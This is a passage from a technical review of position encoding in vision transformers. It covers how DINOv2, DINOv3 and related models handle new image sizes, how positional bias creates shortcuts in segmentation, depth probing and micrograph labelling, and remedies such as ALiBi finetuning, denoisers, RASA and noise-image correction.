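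Models described as following the DINOv3 recipe may not have been trained with the random coordinate changes that prepare a model for new image sizes. *Growing to See* (2026), for example, uses the public ImageNet training recipe, which omits them. That recipe also normalizes row and column coordinates separately, so in an image twice as wide as it is tall, horizontally adjacent patches would be half as far apart in coordinates as vertically adjacent ones.

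Siméoni and colleagues write that rotary encoding lets DINOv3 process images of varying size without adaptation, and one of their experiments supports this. In a later phase of training, they trained the network to match the similarities between patches produced by an earlier version of itself. Segmentation accuracy on the ADE20k dataset rose from 53.6 to 55.7 when they gave the earlier version images of twice the normal size and shrank its feature maps back down to get the target similarities. The earlier version had not been trained on large images, but its features for them were still useful.

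After its main training, DINOv3 was trained for another 10,000 steps on crops of up to 768 pixels. Segmentation then improved as images grew, and feature maps looked stable even above 4,000 pixels. The researchers found that segmentation and similar tasks got much worse if this stage left out the extra loss on patch similarities. DINOv3's performance on large images therefore reflects this additional training as well as its position encoding.

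### Training on many sizes

Other methods also vary the grid during training. The earlier CAPE randomly alters the position coordinates, much as DINOv3 does. FlexiViT varies the patch size, so an image of fixed size produces a different grid each time. At inference, the user can choose large patches for speed or small ones for detail. NaViT trains on images of different sizes and shapes. It learns separate vectors for rows and columns and adds them together. The flexible variant of SigLIP 2 draws on both FlexiViT and NaViT, accepting several sequence lengths and roughly preserving each image's proportions.

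Training on several grid sizes prepares a model for new ones whatever its position encoding, so a good result doesn't show that the encoding itself generalizes. FlexiViT also learned from a stronger ViT with 8-pixel patches, which may account for some of its accuracy. To exclude the effect of multi-size training, Heo and colleagues compared their models with a version of ResFormer, another multi-size method, trained only at 224 pixels. ResFormer-S, which gets its position signal partly from convolutions, scored 77.7% at 512 pixels. A ViT-S scored 75.4% with learned embeddings and 79.1% with mixed rotary encoding.

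### Position signals made from content

Conditional position encoding, introduced by Chu and colleagues, uses a small convolution to combine each patch token with its eight neighbours, then adds the result to the token. The position signal therefore depends on the surrounding content. The same filter works on a grid of any size, so there is no table of positions to resize. Zero padding at the border can also mark the edge of the image, as it does in convolutional networks.

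In tests by Øhrstrøm and colleagues, this method scored 79.2% at the training size, the same as learned embeddings. It scored 1.0 point higher than they did at 384 pixels and 1.5 points higher at 512, but slightly lower at 1,024 (56.6% compared with 57.3%). Avoiding interpolation therefore helps slightly on moderately larger images, but it doesn't prevent the large drop at 1,024 pixels, where the network must still process enlarged content and 21 times as many patches.

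### Detection, segmentation and image generation

Most tests at new sizes use classification, which needs only one correct label for the whole image. Detection and segmentation need accurate information at every location, but researchers usually fine-tune the model on large images first. These results measure how well a position encoding adapts with further training rather than how well it works at an unfamiliar size.

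Under these conditions, Heo and colleagues found that replacing learned embeddings with mixed rotary encoding in ViT-B raised detection accuracy on COCO from 49.4 to 51.2 and segmentation accuracy on ADE20k from 47.7 to 49.6. However, their detector uses windowed attention, so its learned embeddings may have the same mismatch as ViTDet's, and some of the detection gain could come from avoiding it.

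Parabolic encoding's large advantage in classification doesn't carry over to detection at a fixed size. When Øhrstrøm and colleagues trained detectors on COCO at 640 pixels, parabolic encoding scored 38.9 and axial rotary encoding scored 38.8. They did not test the detectors on larger images, where we might expect a difference.

Image generators are a separate case from classifiers, even when they use the same encodings, as FiT does with axial rotary encoding. A classifier can recognise a dog in an enlarged photograph from a few familiar parts, but a generator has to place every part. An encoding that keeps attention local might therefore preserve a classifier's accuracy but leave a generator unable to coordinate distant parts of a picture.

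## Position as a shortcut and a source of biased features

A model uses a positional shortcut when it gets the right answer from where a patch lies instead of what it shows. A classifier that labels the top third of every picture "sky" would do well on landscape photographs but fail on photographs taken from above. Features have positional bias when they vary with a patch's place in the image and not its content. This bias becomes a shortcut when something rewards its use, such as the network's own training task, labels that follow location, or a small classifier later trained on the frozen features.

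### Predicting a hidden patch from its position

In some self-supervised methods, the teacher network assigns every patch to a cluster, and the student has to predict the clusters of the patches hidden from it. Nobody defines the clusters in advance, so training can produce useless ones. Suppose the teacher always puts patch 1 in cluster 1, patch 2 in cluster 2, and so on up to patch 196. The student receives a position signal for every hidden patch, so it can predict each cluster perfectly without using the image.

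*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (2025), which introduces the CAPI method, calls this failure positional collapse. It occurred during training, when the position encoding began to outweigh the content of the patches.

The usual safeguard doesn't help. To stop the teacher from putting every patch into one cluster, these methods push it to use all clusters equally often. In the example, each cluster already receives exactly 1/196 of the patches. *Scalable Patch-Level Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) makes the same point about training terms that reward high entropy over all patches together. With C for the cluster and P for the position, the information that clusters carry about position is:

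I(C; P) = H(C) − H(C | P)

Balancing the clusters over all patches raises only the overall entropy, H(C), and a pure position code does that too. CAPI balances the clusters separately at each position, which also pushes the entropy within a position, H(C | P), to its maximum, so the difference between the two entropies falls to zero. The drawback is that the teacher must use every cluster as often in the top row as in the bottom one, even though sky is more common at the top of photographs.

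The choice of which patches to hide can also favour some locations. Suppose the visible region is a rectangle seven columns wide, placed at random on a 14-column grid. Each of the two middle columns is visible in seven of the rectangle's eight possible horizontal positions, but each outermost column is visible in only one. *Franca* (Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues, 2025), an open model built on DINOv2's training method, shifts the rectangle by a random amount and wraps it around the edges, so that every column is visible half the time.

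### Labels that follow location

In NYU Depth V2, a set of indoor photographs with depth measurements, the floor at the bottom of a picture is usually close to the camera, and the far wall appears higher up. A model trained to predict these measurements can therefore make a rough estimate of a patch's depth from its row alone.

Sanghavi (2026), in *From Edges to Depth*, trained linear probes to predict the average depth of each patch from a frozen ViT-B/16 classifier and from a network with random weights. On a scale where 1 means 10 metres, the lowest error was 0.0875 (about 88 centimetres) for the trained network, at both layer 5 and layer 8, and about 0.107 for the random network. Training lowered the error by about 18% (the paper gives 23%). According to Sanghavi, even the probes on the random network did clearly better than always guessing the average depth.

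Sanghavi suspects that position explains the random network's result. A random ViT still adds a different vector to each grid cell, and a probe can use these vectors to learn the typical depth at each place. But random layers also pass on brightness and colour and mix content from across the image, and two other results suggest that this image information contributes too. The random network's error falls from 0.120 before the first block to about 0.11 in later layers, although the position vectors should be present from the start. Its score for detecting object boundaries also rises from 0.39 to 0.60 over the first three blocks (1 is perfect).

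The study does not test the random network without position vectors, which would show how much of that network's performance depends on them. It also does not test a predictor that receives only the row and column. For the trained network, it would also be useful to subtract each cell's average depth from the labels, so that the probe cannot score well just by learning the usual layout of a room.

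Sanghavi's experiment that removed the depth probe's direction from every hidden state does not replace these controls. The removal raised the error by 49–165%, but a linear probe without its direction gives the same output for every patch, so the error had to rise whether the direction encoded the scene or just the row.

Training on captions may also produce a preference for certain locations. *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models* (2025) measures accuracy after moving a segment of an image to different places. It reports positional bias in encoders trained on image-text pairs, including one that was not a transformer, but no clear bias in a ResNet classifier trained only on images. It concludes that image-text training creates or amplifies the bias. Smaller patches and higher resolution reduced the bias in CLIP models.

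Linear probes recover almost no coordinates from CLIP's patch features. That finding is compatible with this result if CLIP gives some regions more weight in its summary of the whole image.

### Ramp channels and micrographs

Features can also contain shortcuts for tools later built on them. For example, some DINOv2 channels form ramps across every image. Some of these ramps run outwards from the centre, and *What DINO saw* shows them in the same channels for a satellite photograph and an electron microscope image of a nickel alloy.

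A classifier trained on plenty of labelled photographs can learn to ignore the ramps. A linear segmentation layer trained on the VOC 2012 dataset was tested on images that were shifted, with the overflow wrapped around to the opposite side. The overlap between predicted and true regions (mean intersection over union, or mIoU) fell only from 76.2% to 76.0%. A classifier that relied on location would have scored much lower on the shifted images.

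Materials scientists often have far fewer labels. They draw a few strokes on a microscope image, or micrograph, and train a small classifier to label the remaining pixels. A cross-section of a battery electrode has no natural top or left side, so a pixel's location is unrelated to its material, but with few labels the two can appear related. Suppose a user marks three spots of particle and three of pore at random places. The chance that the particle spots are all to the left of the pore spots, or all to the right, is 2 in 20, or 10%. A feature that increases steadily from left to right would then separate the labels perfectly. With ten spots of each, the chance is about 1 in 92,000. A stroke may cover hundreds of pixels, but they are so close together that it counts as roughly one spot.

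Classifiers trained on DINOv2 features combined with standard image filters failed to predict some classes in the centre or at the bottom of battery electrode micrographs. *k*-means clustering, which uses no labels, also divided an image of a steel alloy by location. The researchers chose the clustering examples to illustrate the problem and describe the sparse, scattered labels on the battery images as somewhat adversarial, so these results don't show how common such failures are.

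Going back to classical filters alone is not an attractive solution. Pores in a cut electrode expose material deeper in the sample, which software must count as pore. Classical filters struggle to distinguish this material from material at the cut surface, and ViT features help. In *Maybe you don't need a U-Net* (2025), a classifier that used only ViT features segmented an image poorly because of a positional gradient, but adding ViT features to classical ones clearly improved the results when labels from 22 images were available.

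*Unsupervised Semantic Segmentation Facilitates Model Understanding* (2026) looks for the same problem across many models and layers. Where position had a stronger effect on the features, unsupervised segmentation was worse, with a correlation of −0.59. Position also affected the features of DINOv3-L more than those of DINOv3-B, and DINOv3-L segmented less well. Part of the correlation follows from the definitions, since the researchers count any positional effect beyond that of the true labels as segmentation error. Measurements from different layers of the same model are also not independent.

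### Finetuning DINOv2 with ALiBi

The simplest remedy for ramp channels is to set them to zero. *What DINO saw* zeroed the four most positional channels of DINOv2-S, but a coordinate probe's R² on micrographs fell only from 0.86 to 0.84. The other channels contain weaker traces of location, which a probe can combine.

They therefore replaced the position signal itself and finetuned the network:

1. They set the learned position vectors to zero and added the same fixed ALiBi penalty to every attention head, with distances that wrap around the edges.
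2. They used the output of the original DINOv2 as the training target, with its four most positional channels set to zero.
3. They trained on photographs at 224 pixels for 15 epochs, then at 518 pixels for five.

The training targets still contain positional bias. With wrapped distances, however, the position signal does not distinguish one location from another, so the new network cannot reproduce a ramp that is the same on every image but can still reproduce the part of the target that depends on content.

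After finetuning, R² was −0.06 on micrographs. It was 0.26 on textures, perhaps because some of those photographs contain real gradients of light or depth.

To measure the practical benefit, the researchers segmented micrographs of nickel superalloys. They trained classifiers on five images and tested them on 17 others, adding labels in rounds of one stroke per class per image. All the classifiers also received classical filter outputs.

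| Features added to the filters | mIoU after one round | Best mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| Original DINOv2 | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| DINOv2 finetuned with ALiBi | 0.57 | 0.75 |

The gap is largest when labels are scarcest, as we would expect if the original features were letting the classifier use location.

Finetuning could have reduced the bias by damaging the network, regardless of which position signal replaced the old one. As a control, the researchers repeated the procedure with fixed sinusoidal embeddings. The gradients reappeared, even though the target had the same four channels set to zero. This supports the view that the new encoding reduced the bias, though the evidence consists of feature maps without an R² score.

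A version with no position signal avoided the gradients but could not separate identical patches from different things, such as a cat's white shoulder and a white background. The ALiBi version had less trouble with this. On VOC 2012, the original model scored 76.2%, the version without position 75.7% and the ALiBi version 76.9%, so scores on this standard benchmark barely reflect the bias or its removal.

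The fixed penalty seems to matter as well. When each head could learn its own, some long-range gradients returned.

The method needs more memory because it stores a distance for every pair of patches. An image of 1,500×1,500 pixels has 107×107 = 11,449 patches and about 131 million pairs. At four bytes each, the distances take up 524 MB, which matches the reported increase from 240 to 765 MB. Doubling the image's width and height would multiply the memory needed for these distances by about 16.

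The finetuned model also handles large objects less well. In a photograph of a dog enlarged from 518 to 1,246 pixels, DINOv2 and DINOv3 still gave similar features to all parts of the head, while the ALiBi features followed local colour and texture. Leaving the distances unscaled reduces this problem but brings back some of the positional bias.

### Removing position from finished features

Other researchers leave the pretrained network unchanged and correct its output. Yang and colleagues trace the grid-like artefacts in ViT feature maps to the position embeddings. DINOv2 produces similar patterns when given no image, and the patterns stay in place as a video's content changes. A DINOv2 trained without position embeddings did not produce them.

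Separating content from position by comparing many crops of each image is too slow for everyday use. Denoising Vision Transformers therefore trains a single transformer block on 10,000 images whose features were cleaned this way, so that it can predict clean features in one pass. This denoiser raised DINOv2-B's segmentation score from 83.6% to 84.8% on VOC 2012 and from 47.3% to 48.7% on ADE20K.

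The score for unsupervised object discovery on VOC 2007 rose much more, from 30.8% to 58.0%. But that test finds objects by the length of their feature vectors, so any correction that shortens background vectors would raise the score. The gain is therefore weak evidence about position.

It is less clear how much positional information the denoiser removes. A measure of how strongly DINOv2's features depend on coordinates fell from 0.44 to 0.22, but this drop was measured on the content recovered from many crops. *What DINO saw* tested the one-pass denoiser on DINOv2-S and found that R² fell only from 0.86 to 0.80. The denoiser weakened the left-to-right gradient and made the vertical one more prominent.

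Venkataramanan and colleagues remove position from Franca with linear algebra. They had grouped patches from COCO photographs into 65,000 clusters and found that many of DINOv2's clusters contained patches from one fixed part of the image. Their remedy, called RASA (removal of absolute spatial attributes), works as follows:

1. Train a small model to predict each patch's row and column from its feature vector z. It has one weight vector for each axis.
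2. Turn the two weight vectors into perpendicular vectors of length 1, u_r and u_c.
3. Subtract the part of z that lies along them: z′ = z − (z · u_r)u_r − (z · u_c)u_c.
4. Repeat the process on the new features, for eight rounds in total.

The rounds combine into a single matrix that can be merged into the network's last layer, so the correction adds no computation at inference. It removes at most 16 of ViT-B's 768 dimensions.

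The correction raised the score only slightly when each patch was labelled by finding similar patches in annotated images, from 76.2% to 76.7% on VOC and from 35.0% to 35.3% on ADE20K. A trained linear segmentation layer gained nothing, probably because it could already ignore the positional directions. The ADE20K score also depends on the number of rounds. It was 34.2% after one round, lower than with no correction, and 35.1% after ten.

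DINOv3 benefits more from this kind of correction. In *INSID3*, Cuttano, Trivigno and colleagues (2026) found that a patch on the left of one image tends to match patches on the left of an unrelated image, especially in plain backgrounds. DINOv3's training randomly rescales the patch coordinates, but this evidently didn't prevent the bias. The researchers suspect that the bias comes from the loss that keeps patch similarities stable during training, and note that the rotary encoding may also contribute.

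The method finds the positional directions by passing one image of random noise through the network and applying a singular value decomposition to the resulting features. It then removes the 500 strongest directions before comparing images. On a test of matching points, such as the same part of two different animals, this raised DINOv3-B's accuracy from 59.8% to 66.4% at the loosest distance threshold. DINOv2 scored 66.8% without the correction and 67.1% with it, so the correction removed most of the gap between the two models.

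Five hundred directions is a lot for a model with 768 dimensions, or for DINOv3-L with 1,024. Position alone is unlikely to need so many, so the noise image must also reveal directions related to how the network processes noise. Removing them still helped, but removing too many shrank the benefit and eventually reversed it.

The table compares the remedies. The starting scores differ because the models and evaluation methods do, so only the changes are informative.

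| Remedy | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALiBi finetuning | DINOv2-S | VOC 2012, linear layer | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| ALiBi finetuning | DINOv2-S | Superalloys, one round of labels | 29% | 57% |
| Denoiser | DINOv2-B | VOC 2012, linear layer | 83.6% | 84.8% |
| RASA | Franca-B | VOC 2012, linear layer | 89.4% | 89.4% |
| RASA | Franca-B | VOC 2012, similar patches | 76.2% | 76.7% |
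| Noise-image correction | DINOv3-B | Matching points | 59.8% | 66.4% |
| Noise-image correction | DINOv3-L | COCO, one labelled example | 54.5% | 57.6% |

Removing positional information helps most when a method compares patches directly or learns from very few labels. Linear layers trained on thousands of images gain about a point or less.

### Medical and aerial images

Cuttano and colleagues also tested their correction on specialised images. They used an existing method that finds matching points with DINOv3 and passes them to Segment Anything, and gave it one labelled example per task.

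| Images | Original features | Position removed |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | 50.9% | 51.8% |
| Aerial photographs | 46.7% | 47.6% |
| Underwater scenes | 50.5% | 52.9% |
| Chest X-rays | 56.1% | 60.0% |

The correction produced its largest gain on chest X-rays. This is surprising because lungs appear in roughly the same place in every image, so we might expect a location signal to help. Two X-rays rarely line up exactly, though, and matches based on location may have landed just outside the lungs. The 500 removed directions may also have contained something else that interfered with matching.

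These scores measure how well features match between images, not whether a classifier trained on thousands of X-rays or satellite images uses location as a shortcut. Testing that would require moving the relevant content to unusual places or evaluating the classifier on images with a different layout.

### When location is useful evidence

In some tasks, location is part of the answer. An object detector has to report where each object is, and LLaVA-7B's score for drawing boxes collapsed when researchers shuffled its image tokens. Location can also help identify content. Cuttano and colleagues give the example of sky, which segmentation models can recognise partly by its place in the picture. They remove position only when comparing two images, and keep the original features for grouping patches within one image, where spatial structure helps.

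*What DINO saw* lists layered materials, fixed experimental setups and images with real spatial gradients as cases where positional features may be useful. If a microscope always shows the coating above the substrate, a classifier that uses a patch's row is relying on a fact about the sample. The same applies to a fixed camera above a conveyor belt, as long as the camera stays in place.

Depth estimation lies somewhere in between. Yang and colleagues found that their denoiser improved depth estimates for most models, but for DeiT-III the share of accurate estimates fell from 72.2% to 71.4%. The denoiser may have removed some useful information about location, though such a small drop could have other causes.

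Users who need location can add it to features that lack it. The image-analysis program ilastik, for example, can give a classifier each pixel's coordinates as separate inputs, which the user can include for a layered material and leave out for a uniform one. Position is much harder to leave out when it is mixed into hundreds of channels.
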